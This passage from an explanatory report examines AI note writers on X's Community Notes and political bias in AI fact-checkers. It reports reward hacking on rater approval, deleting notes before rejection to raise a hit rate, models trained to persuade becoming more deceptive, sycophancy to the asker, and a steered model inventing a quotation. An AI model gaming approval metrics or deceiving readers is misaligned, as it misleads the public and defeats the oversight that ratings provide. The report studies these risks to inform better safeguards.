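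Despite these improvements, only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. They did worse on every subject the researchers examined. A lack of ratings is one likely reason. Half of the Collaborative Notes had five or fewer raters across all their versions, too few for a note to be shown. The median was 12 raters for other AI notes and 23 for human notes.

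The people who did rate them were more politically polarised than other raters and had rated nearly four times as many notes on average. Experienced raters may give better suggestions, but a polarised group will find it harder to agree.

The posts may have been harder as well. Nobody had proposed any other kind of note on 76.5% of the posts with a Collaborative Note. Other contributors may have passed over these posts because they were obscure or difficult to check, which would help explain the low success rate. When X did show a Collaborative Note, it was the only helpful note on the post 65.9% of the time. These notes therefore reached some readers who would otherwise have seen no correction, a benefit that success rates don't measure.

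Each revision also has to collect its own ratings. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and the figure fell to 21.7% by the fifth version. De and colleagues suggest notifying earlier raters and carrying some of the old ratings forward. The system could measure how much opinion changed among people who rated both versions, and use that change to estimate how everyone else would rate the new one. The estimate would be reliable only if the people who came back had similar views to those who didn't.

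## Rater approval as the goal an AI writer is trained for

X also uses contributors' ratings to train AI systems that write notes. Li and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and called it reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and gradually learns to produce more like those that scored well. RLCF takes these scores from the whole Community Notes crowd, whereas chatbot developers often base them on the preferences of a small group of hired raters.

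Contributors could not rate every practice note, so a second model, called a reward model, learns from past ratings to predict how different types of raters would judge a new note. The training program combines these predictions into an expected i_n, the score that X's algorithm gives a note after accounting for raters' viewpoints, and rewards the AI writer for raising it. A draft that only left-leaning raters seem likely to approve would receive a low reward. Human raters still judge the finished notes, and their ratings can feed the next round of training.

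Li and colleagues worried that their plan could lead to "helpfulness hacking" and that AI writers would settle into one bland, inoffensive style. To prevent that sameness, they suggested rewarding unusual approaches as well as high predicted scores. They also worried that a flood of AI notes could exhaust the raters, and that human writers might lose interest if machines did most of the work.

### The rules for AI writers

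Any developer can connect an AI writer to X's public interface. The writer receives a list of posts that users have questioned and submits notes on them. Each note can have up to 280 characters and must include a link, according to X's developer documentation.

Rater approval matters even before an AI writer publishes anything. The small model that checks its trial notes for opinion was trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. Few writers fail this check. Miller and colleagues report that of the 65 accounts that had started the admission process, five failed it and 32 went on to publish notes. The rest either never submitted enough trial notes or qualified but published nothing.

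After admission, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes judged not helpful) ÷ all notes

One version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers do not suffer for choosing posts that few people see. The limit rises steeply:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
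| 20% or more | 500 |

These are demanding standards. Among human-written notes with a decision or at least ten ratings, X shows 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could publish about five notes a day. Writers with good records also get access to longer lists of posts. The shortest list has about 428 posts a day, each with several formal requests for a note. The longest has about 24,000, and a single user asking Grok whether a post is true can put it on that list.

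The formula contains no measure of accuracy. It also rewards writers for deleting notes that raters are about to reject. Suppose X has shown 20 of a writer's last 100 notes and raters have rejected ten. The hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If the writer had deleted those ten before raters rejected them, they would still count in the total but not as rejections. The hit rate would be 20%, and the daily limit would rise towards 500.

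### How the Community Writer works

The Community Writer is the largest user of this interface. The six people who wrote the paper describing it all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they were evaluating their own product. They have released its code, and they say it has no private access to X's data and faces the same limits as any other AI writer.

The program first predicts which posts will end up with a shown note, whoever writes it. It uses each post's text and popularity and its author's history, including earlier notes on that author's posts. It then gives the promising posts to two writing models. One is Grok 4.20, which works from detailed instructions. The other is CN Grok, a version of Grok that X's team trained on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. Miller and colleagues do not give the reward formula, so CN Grok's training may differ from what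 Li and colleagues proposed.

Each model searches the web and X, and can decline to write a note if the post is not misleading or the sources are too weak. Otherwise it writes up to three drafts, and the opinion checker from the admission test picks the best. That draft then goes through several filters. One is another customised version of Grok, trained to predict whether X will show the note. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, to avoid repeating mistakes.

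After publishing a note, the program checks its ratings every minute. It can see how raters on each side and in the middle have voted, and it may delete the note after as few as three ratings if failure looks very likely. It can also submit a revised note one or three hours later. Few posts make it through the whole process, as the figures for the longest list in June 2026 show:

| Stage | Posts |
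|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Judged likely to get a shown note | 116,649 |
| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted | 8,981 |
| Note shown | 946 |

A post that drops out can return on a shorter list if more users ask for a note.

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of shown notes, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Its notes received 55% of all views of shown notes. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17% for notes by top human writers. These figures should ease the fear that AI-written notes will exhaust raters, although the program saves ratings partly by deleting notes before many people have judged them.

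The effect on human writers is less clear. On 42% of the posts with a shown note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But some may have stopped trying to compete with a program that usually proposes a note first, and others may never have seen the post.

X showed 86% more notes per day, counting all writers, in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer arrived. Miller and colleagues did not measure how many of the Community Writer's notes were true.

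### Why approval and accuracy can come apart

Critics can argue that rater approval is a dangerous goal even if every rater is honest. Ratings are an imperfect sign of accuracy, and the Community Writer selects very strictly for them. This could widen the gap between ratings and accuracy until persuasive or safe notes displace true and needed ones. That would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

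Ratings are certainly imperfect, but it is hard to say by how much. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used AI judges to test 1,268 health notes, half of which raters had judged helpful. The judges checked in turn whether each note's evidence was relevant, whether the note represented it correctly, and whether the note would help a reader. Only 73% of the notes that raters had judged helpful passed all three tests. Wu and colleagues concluded that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

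The 27% of notes that failed were not necessarily false. A true note could fail because its evidence was only loosely relevant or because the AI judges were wrong. The medical reviewers judged nearly all their sample of COVID-19 vaccine notes accurate, but they were asking a different question, so both results could be right.

The selection is strict. Predicted or actual approval affects whether a writer is admitted, its daily limit, which posts it works on, how it is trained, which drafts it chooses, and which notes it submits and deletes. On the longest list, only 12% of the posts with a draft led to a submitted note.

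But strict selection does not have to make notes less accurate. Suppose a note's approval score is the sum of its accuracy and its appeal, which are unrelated and follow identical bell curves. Notes that score 2 points above average will typically be 1 point above average in both accuracy and appeal. Notes that score 4 points above average will typically be 2 points above average in both. The gap between approval and accuracy is twice as large for the higher-scoring notes, but they are also more accurate.

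The danger is greater if appeal comes at the expense of accuracy. For example, raters may prefer a flat statement to one with a necessary caveat, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to leave the caveat out. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), language models trained to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media became modestly more successful but disproportionately more deceptive, even when instructed to stay truthful.

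Community Notes raters differ from those audiences because they have to agree across political lines and can mark a note as incorrect. The experiment therefore makes the problem plausible for CN Grok but doesn't show that it has happened. Li and Bakker's field trial can't resolve this either, because they did not train their AI writer on ratings.

### Notes that the system may never write

There is stronger evidence that some posts don't get the notes they need. The Community Writer's model for selecting posts learns from whether earlier posts received a note that was shown. A true post that needed no correction and a false post on which raters deadlocked both count as failures. The model would therefore learn to skip posts like those about the Los Angeles vote rumour. The filter that predicts whether X will show a draft has the same weakness.

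The daily limits also give independent developers a reason to choose topics where raters approve a larger share of notes. Suppose an AI writer covers disputed election claims, with 8% of its notes shown and 3% rejected. It is allowed to publish up to 15 notes a day. Another covers obvious hoaxes, with 22% shown and 2% rejected, and is allowed up to 500. The developer of the election writer could get a much higher limit by switching to hoaxes, even if all the election notes were accurate.

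Miller and colleagues' data cannot show whether the Community Writer avoids divisive subjects. The researchers divide shown notes into ten topics and report who wrote them, but this breakdown leaves out the posts and drafts that the program rejected. They do report that, on the longest list, post selection discards about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote a successful note, but they don't break that figure down by topic. The figure also covers only posts on which raters agreed, so almost by definition it misses subjects on which they deadlock.

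A low number of notes about politics could reflect either avoidance or sensible restraint. To tell which, X would have to publish how many posts on each topic pass each stage, and independent reviewers would have to judge which posts needed a note.

Claims that are hard to check may also be less likely to get a note. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines on which contributors had proposed notes between January 2024 and June 2025. They asked 382 people in the United States how believable the posts were and how hard they would be to check. X had shown a note on 10.5% of the posts that seemed easy to check, but on only 4.6% of those that seemed both hard to check and believable.

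Contributors had written as many notes on the hard posts as on the easier ones. But each extra point on the five-point difficulty scale was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings for the post's leading note, and raters were no more likely to call the notes incorrect. Wack and colleagues also had an AI system check the posts, which did not find the hard ones more likely to be true, and they concluded that raters were avoiding the effort.

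The difficulty scores were rough, since only two people judged each post and they often disagreed. Still, an AI writer trained on these results would learn to correct obvious falsehoods and leave the believable ones alone.

### Raters, sources and professional reviewers

Defenders of the system can reply that a diverse crowd is hard to fool. Wack and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen and others in which groups of as few as twelve laypeople, balanced by party, judged news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. This is good evidence that ordinary people can check facts, but participants in such experiments have to judge whatever they are given, while contributors on X can skip anything that looks difficult.

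X's algorithm also excludes raters whose ratings consistently conflict with its decisions, as *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) explains. Wack and colleagues summarise that study's simulations, in which more than 40% of helpful notes stayed hidden under realistic assumptions. An AI writer trained on the results could wrongly learn that such notes are unhelpful.

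Notes must cite sources, which raters can check, but raters may not open the links. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Solovev and Pröllochs in which the odds of a helpful rating were 2.33 times higher for notes with an external link. Links to highly biased sources made a helpful rating less likely, so raters do seem to notice where a link leads. A writer trained on their ratings could still learn to add respectable links that do not support its claim. X's submission form includes a question about whether the sources are trustworthy, but the AI writer answers it for its own note.

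The Community Writer has a much better safeguard for posts with pictures or video, a filter that compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a video is old, the cited page must show exactly the same footage. This should have stopped the Boston draft. But X does not require other AI writers to pass this test, and Miller and colleagues do not report how often the filter makes mistakes.

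Professional reviewers could check accuracy more directly. In 2022, Twitter's *Building a better Birdwatch* mentioned a new collaboration with the Associated Press and Reuters to help assess the quality of notes. X's *Introduction* to the programme says that professional reviewers gave most notes in the pilot high ratings for accuracy and rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate. It gives no figures, and "rarely agreed" doesn't cover notes that only some reviewers thought were inaccurate.

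These reviews took place before X had AI writers. They support the view that approval used to be a fairly good sign of accuracy, but they can't show that it still is, because training a writer to win approval may make approval an unreliable sign of accuracy.

In *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), 29 fact-checkers told interviewers that AI note writers could support professional fact-checking but not replace it. X could pay professional fact-checkers to regularly review a random sample of each AI writer's notes, and count every confirmed error as several rejections when it sets the writer's daily limit. AI writers would then have an incentive to avoid mistakes that raters miss.

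AI systems could also help judge the notes. Wu and colleagues propose that AI judges check a note's evidence and correctness before its helpfulness, so that good style can't make up for an unsupported claim. But by "correct" they mean faithful to the cited sources, which may be wrong. An AI judge may also make the same mistakes as an AI writer.

Li and colleagues suggest instead that one AI system could argue against a note and another defend it, so that a human rater sees the note's weaknesses before deciding. This might help with hard claims, but raters would have to read the debate, and many already skip notes that take effort.

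### An experiment to separate approval from accuracy

X has already run part of an experiment that could test whether training for approval makes notes less accurate. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit a note by Grok 4.20 alongside the one by CN Grok. Specialists could check these pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. If CN Grok's notes won more approval but contained more errors, that would suggest its training had this effect. The two models work from different instructions, so a cleaner test would give them the same ones.

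Both notes in each pair had passed the filters, so the specialists should also check drafts that the filters rejected. The researchers could sort all the drafts by predicted approval and see whether accuracy rises with it. If accuracy levels off or falls among the highest-scoring drafts, stricter selection is making the notes more appealing but not more accurate. If many accurate and needed drafts on divisive subjects have low scores, the filters are steering the writer away from those subjects. Raters recruited from both political sides could judge the drafts outside X, so that no false note reaches the public.

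The sample would have to be large because errors may be rare. If 2% of one model's notes were false and 4% of the other's, researchers would need about 1,100 notes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Community Writer submitted more than a thousand notes a day in June, so the main constraint would be the specialists' time.

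## Political bias and equal treatment

An AI fact-checker can be accurate on average and still treat one political side worse than the other. People who call a checker biased may mean any of four things:

| Kind of bias | What it means | What researchers need to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal flagging | The checker judges a larger share of one side's posts false | A count of verdicts by party |
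| Unequal error rates | The checker misses more of one side's falsehoods, or wrongly flags more of its true posts | Verdicts known to be right |
| Different treatment of matched claims | The verdict changes when only the speaker's party changes | Copies of one claim with different speakers |
| Skewed selection | The checker examines one side's claims more often, or prefers one side's sources | A record of the claims and sources it passed over |

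Unequal flagging is the easiest to measure, but a checker that treats everyone alike can produce it. Suppose two sides each publish 100 posts, of which 40 are false on side A and 20 on side B. The checker catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, whoever wrote them:

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 |
| True posts flagged | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 |
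| All flags | 42 | 26 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 14% | 31% |

Side A could complain that it gets many more flags, and side B that a flag on its posts is more than twice as likely to be a mistake. The checker can't satisfy both complaints by adjusting its standards. To make side B's flags as reliable as side A's, it would have to wrongly flag only 3 of side B's 80 true posts, which would protect side B's honest users much better. To give side B 42 flags without missing more of side A's falsehoods, it would have to flag 24 of side B's true posts.

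Equal error rates are the best of these standards for a fact-checker, because a true post then has the same chance of being flagged whoever wrote it. But a checker can have equal error rates and still be inaccurate. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini with PolitiFact's ratings. At the chosen cut-off, the model recognised 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. With those error rates, the checker in the example would flag about 66 of side A's posts and 57 of side B's. Those totals are closer together than 42 and 26, but 44% of the flags on side A's posts and 67% of those on side B's would be wrong.

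### Why Republican posts get more flags

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity both rate posts by Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. The verdict counts alone are not enough to establish why. In the example, a fair checker flagged 42 posts from side A and 26 from side B, but an unfair one could produce the same totals. If 30 posts on each side were false, it might flag 27 false and 15 true posts from side A, but 24 false and only 2 true posts from side B.

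Some of the evidence for a real difference doesn't depend on professional fact-checkers. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 Community Notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts with a proposed note and 70% of those whose note reached helpful status, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. The bridging algorithm makes it unlikely that hostile left-leaning contributors produced this result alone. Notes on Republicans' posts also reached helpful status more often, at 10.4% compared with 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts, whereas they should have failed more often if those contributors had been proposing weak notes.

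The researchers found more posts by Democrats than by Republicans in a random sample, so the number of posts doesn't explain the difference either. But the sample doesn't show how many posts made factual claims or how many people saw them. The notes also cover only posts that someone chose to challenge.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Conservative users were more likely to be suspended, but they also shared more links to low-quality news sites. The difference in sharing held even when only Republican laypeople judged the sites' quality, which is a good answer to the charge that liberal experts had defined "low quality". However, a low-quality site can publish a true story, so a link to one isn't necessarily misinformation.

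The same charge applies to tests of AI checkers, because the reference labels may be slanted. Comparing a model's verdicts with PolitiFact's, for example, can't reveal a slant that the two share. If professionals wrongly called ten of one side's true posts false, a system that copied all their verdicts would be biased too, but its measured error rate would be zero for both sides.

To find out why Grok rates Republican posts inaccurate more often, researchers could draw a random sample of posts from each party rather than use the posts that users ask about. They could submit each post with and without its author's identity. If Grok called fewer Republican posts false when the names were removed, it would be reacting to the author. If the gap between the parties remained, fact-checkers chosen by both parties could judge the same posts without seeing who wrote them or how Grok answered. Similar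 error rates for the two parties would point to a real difference in the posts' accuracy, while wrongly flagging a larger share of Republican posts would show bias.

### The same claim from a different speaker

The most direct tests keep the claim fixed and change who makes it. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) presented PolitiFact claims as social media posts by invented people and asked language models whether the claims were true. For 552 politically neutral claims, some profiles included "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican". The researchers compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

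Post-training made Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B more suspicious of Republicans relative to Democrats, and made OLMo-2 32B less so. The largest shift was equivalent to about 2.5 percentage points on a claim the model was unsure about, and the other two to about one point. Effects this small need a control, because elsewhere in the project training changed models' reactions to a non-political detail, a favourite-colour emoji in the profile, by slightly more than one point.

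AlDahoul and Zaki mainly studied whether a poster's job affected how AI models judged a claim. In October 2026 they tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 800 claims. None was more suspicious of a line cook or warehouse worker than of an accountant or executive. This is reassuring about class bias, but they did not report testing party labels on these models.

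All seven models did become more suspicious when a profile showed two earlier false posts. A person's record is at least evidence about that person, but a checker could use party membership in the same way. Suppose a checker starts from the rates in the earlier example and finds evidence that is twice as likely to turn up when a claim is false. The chance that the claim is false rises from 40% to 57% for side A, and from 20% to 33% for side B. If the checker flags anything above 50%, it will flag a claim by someone on side A and pass the identical claim by someone on side B.

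Using a speaker's party to judge a claim could make the checker more accurate on average, but it is indefensible as a fact-check, since the speaker's party doesn't change whether the claim is true. Developers may also lose little by withholding party labels. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) tested models on a standard set of political statements, with and without the speaker and party. Party affiliation did not significantly help the models judge the statements, and naming the speaker helped GPT-4 and Gemini only marginally. A checker sometimes needs the speaker's name to understand a claim, such as a senator's statement that "I voted against this bill", but it can look up the vote without assuming anything about the senator's honesty.

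A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views on 70–77% of the questions. That range fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Claiming to be an academic researcher made little difference. These were opinion questions, and verdicts on facts may vary less with the asker. But people tag Grok from public accounts, so a test of Grok should vary the asker's profile as well as the profile of the post's author.

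### What AI companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a matched-prompt test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one argument for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

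| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic tested the Claude models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. It also used its own model to grade its competitors, though it checked the grades against other models' and found that GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness judgments. Human graders agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. The model graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral and helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

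By September 2026, even-handedness scores were close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests to write humorous political stories and to try to persuade the user, neither of which has much to do with checking facts.

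OpenAI tested how far slanted questions pull a model off balance. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
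- covering only one side where several views are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI scored its models for political bias on a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral questions, and charged liberal questions biased their answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure includes conversations that had nothing to do with politics.

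Neither test measures bias in verdicts. A user who asks for the best case for each of two health policies should get two equally good answers. But if one user asks whether a vote count was rigged and another asks whether it was sound, both should get the same answer, even though it will disappoint one of them. A model could score 100% for even-handedness and still wrongly flag more of one party's true claims than the other's. OpenAI also left web search out of its test because search relies on separate systems for finding and choosing sources. This is a reasonable way to isolate the model, but a fact-checker's bias may come from those systems.

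### Tests in other countries

Both companies mainly tested American politics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions and compared their votes with those of real parties. The models' votes were generally centre-left or centrist. In a separate test of how they treated named parties, the models were biased against right-conservative ones. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. A vote on a motion is also an opinion, so a model that votes with the centre-left could still fact-check each party's claims correctly.

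Forcing a model to choose between two parties can exaggerate its political lean. In *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues from the AI security company Enkrypt AI showed six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and made them choose the more plausible one. American Democrats received 600 favourable associations and Republicans 48. Among Indian parties, the governing BJP received the most favourable associations and also the most unfavourable. Because the sentences gave no evidence for either party, a model with a very slight preference could pick the same one every time. The results therefore show the direction of the preference but not how strongly it would affect a verdict based on evidence.

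A German test, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), came closer to fact-checking by examining whether models challenge a false assumption built into a prompt. GPT did so most reliably when the prompt involved the right-wing AfD, for example together with the left-wing Die Linke, and less reliably when it linked Die Linke with the centre-left SPD. This might reflect hostility to the AfD, but the models were also better at rejecting unlikely scenarios, and a scenario that links two distant parties may sound less likely.

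Language is another possible source of unequal treatment. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites research by Yuksel and colleagues in which models' political orientation shifted with the language of the question. A checker used in several countries should therefore be tested on the same claims in each language, and fact-checkers who speak those languages should compare the verdicts.

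### Does training for truth create a political lean?

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on established facts keeps politics out of it. They used reward models, which score text for use in training. They trained models of three sizes on each of four sets of true and false statements about subjects such as school science and everyday facts, after removing the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

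Left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left. The models strongly preferred left-leaning statements on labour unions and also preferred them on climate and energy, but they preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether wording could explain the lean. A model might confuse false statements with right-leaning ones if both used more negative words, for instance. They trained a simple program that used only short runs of words, and it reproduced the lean for one of the four datasets but not for the other three, so the cause remains unknown.

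The experiment does not show that the facts favour the left or that the datasets are slanted. Many political statements express values, which science questions cannot prove true or false, so a model that scores them is using associations from elsewhere, perhaps from its original training text. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have expressed one side's views better. The models were small and scored statements without evidence to consult. The study is a good reason to test checkers trained on facts for political lean, but not to stop training them that way.

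### A partisan direction inside a model

Researchers can also look for political lean in a model's internal calculations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. At each of the model's 32 layers, Tam trained a simple classifier to tell Republican from Democratic tweets using only the model's internal numbers. Given one random tweet from each party, the classifier at layer 18 would score the Republican tweet as more Republican about 94.5% of the time. Tam could then use the pattern this classifier had learned to push the internal numbers towards either party while the model was writing, or to remove that pattern from them.

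The pushes changed how the model completed 150 political prompts. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage after a push to the left, and with a prediction of "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. It attributed that phrase to a real Republican congressman, Mo Brooks. Tam could find no source for such quotations. Invented evidence is worse than a slanted tone in a fact-checker, because readers may take the quotation as proof.

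Removing the partisan component did not reliably make the model neutral. The model then gave a plain description of Bernie Sanders, but its completion about Medicare became an attack on the policy, and its completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the model, may involve more than one direction, or may return in later layers. The experiment artificially steered one small model as it completed unfinished sentences, so it does not show how much this direction affects ordinary verdicts. A developer who removed this direction from a fact-checker would still have to test its answers.

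### Slanted evidence and unequal scrutiny

A checker may apply one standard to every claim and still gather better evidence for one side. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) had Llama 3.1 write passages for and against claims and used them to influence the search for evidence. The model refused to write in support of some claims, including claims about Trump, but readily wrote criticism of them. This changed which documents the system retrieved, although its final verdicts stayed fairly stable. Verdicts might be less stable on a breaking story with only a few reports. Developers can test for this imbalance by having the system search for evidence on both sides of each claim and recording when it refuses.

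Which claims a checker examines can matter as much as how accurately it judges them. Suppose two parties each published 30 falsehoods, and a checker that catches 90% of the falsehoods it examines reviewed all of one party's posts but a random third of the other's. It would expose 27 falsehoods from the first party and about nine from the second, yet pass every test of error rates and matched claims. X's Community Writer faces this risk because it chooses posts partly by whether the author has received notes before. That may be an efficient way to find falsehoods, but it brings extra scrutiny to whichever side has received more notes. X could measure the effect by having the program also check a random sample of posts from each side, whether or not anyone had questioned them.

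## When people believe an AI verdict, and when they should

A verdict, right or wrong, has little effect if nobody believes it. Persuasion, trust and reliance are easily confused ways of responding to a verdict. Persuasion is a change in what someone believes. Trust is a willingness to depend on a source. Reliance is acting on a verdict, for example by repeating it without checking it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, distinguish trust from reliance because people may also follow bad advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision.

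None of the three is good in itself. According to a definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four things that can happen when someone starts out disagreeing with the AI:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person changes their mind | Warranted reliance | Over-reliance |
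| The person keeps their view | Under-reliance | Warranted self-reliance |

An experiment that uses only correct verdicts cannot show how people respond to incorrect ones. Careful and gullible readers will both end up believing the truth, and the gullible ones may even do better.

### Wrong and unsure verdicts from ChatGPT

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran an early experiment that included bad verdicts. They showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans and asked some whether they believed each one and others whether they would share it. Some people saw only the headlines. Others also saw a human fact-check, saw a check by ChatGPT 3.5, or could click to see ChatGPT's check. ChatGPT could not search the web, and its verdicts were poor on true headlines:

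| | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. Compulsory ChatGPT checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

ChatGPT's mistakes did more damage than you would expect from this average. When it called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, although there were only two such headlines. People who chose to see ChatGPT's checks were also more likely to believe false headlines, even those it had correctly called false. They may have been more inclined to believe headlines to begin with, so this doesn't show that the checks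 misled them.

The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because current chatbots search the web and give clear verdicts far more often. It is also weak evidence on whether people prefer human fact-checkers to AI, since ChatGPT reached the right verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines.

### Chatbots that share or oppose the reader's politics

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested a much better checker, a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and answered follow-up questions. They built a left-leaning version and a right-leaning one, each with its own list of news outlets and instructions to express that side's principles. Both also had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each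 one, and then rated it again.

The left-leaning version was right about 88–91% of headlines, and the right-leaning version about 80–91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true. But people also followed the chatbots when they were wrong:

| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust when right | Change in trust when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True", first experiment | +0.93 | +0.45 |
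| "True", second experiment | +1.09 | +0.27 |
| "False", first experiment | −0.78 | −0.96 |
| "False", second experiment | −0.85 | −1.02 |

Mistaken "true" verdicts raised people's trust in a headline much less than correct ones did, so people had some resistance to them. People showed no such resistance to mistaken "false" verdicts, which lowered trust even more than correct ones, perhaps because people trusted the true headlines more at the start and their ratings had further to fall. The averages for wrong verdicts are less certain because the chatbots made few mistakes.

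Readers who react like this can still benefit, provided the checker is accurate enough. If a checker is right with probability a, whether a headline is true or false, the first experiment's averages imply:

change in the gap between trust in true and false headlines = 1.71a − 1.41(1 − a)

A checker that was right 90% of the time would widen the gap by about 1.4 points, and one that was right 60% of the time by only about 0.5. Below 45%, readers would be better off without the checker. "Unverifiable" verdicts had less predictable effects. They lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first experiment but raised it by 0.19 in the second.

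Trust in false headlines fell by about the same amount whether or not people saw the chatbot as politically close to them. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered mainly for true headlines that were far from the reader's own views. Correct verdicts on those headlines raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant from the reader.

In the second experiment people chose which chatbot to use, and politics mattered much more. The left-leaning version attracted 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People prefer a chatbot from their own side but will mostly accept a verdict from the other. This is good when the corrections are accurate, but if an owner slants a chatbot, readers may not discount its verdicts, even when they notice the slant.

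### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

A conversation can change beliefs that people have held for years. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had a chatbot argue against it. The effects were unusually large for a correction, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations.

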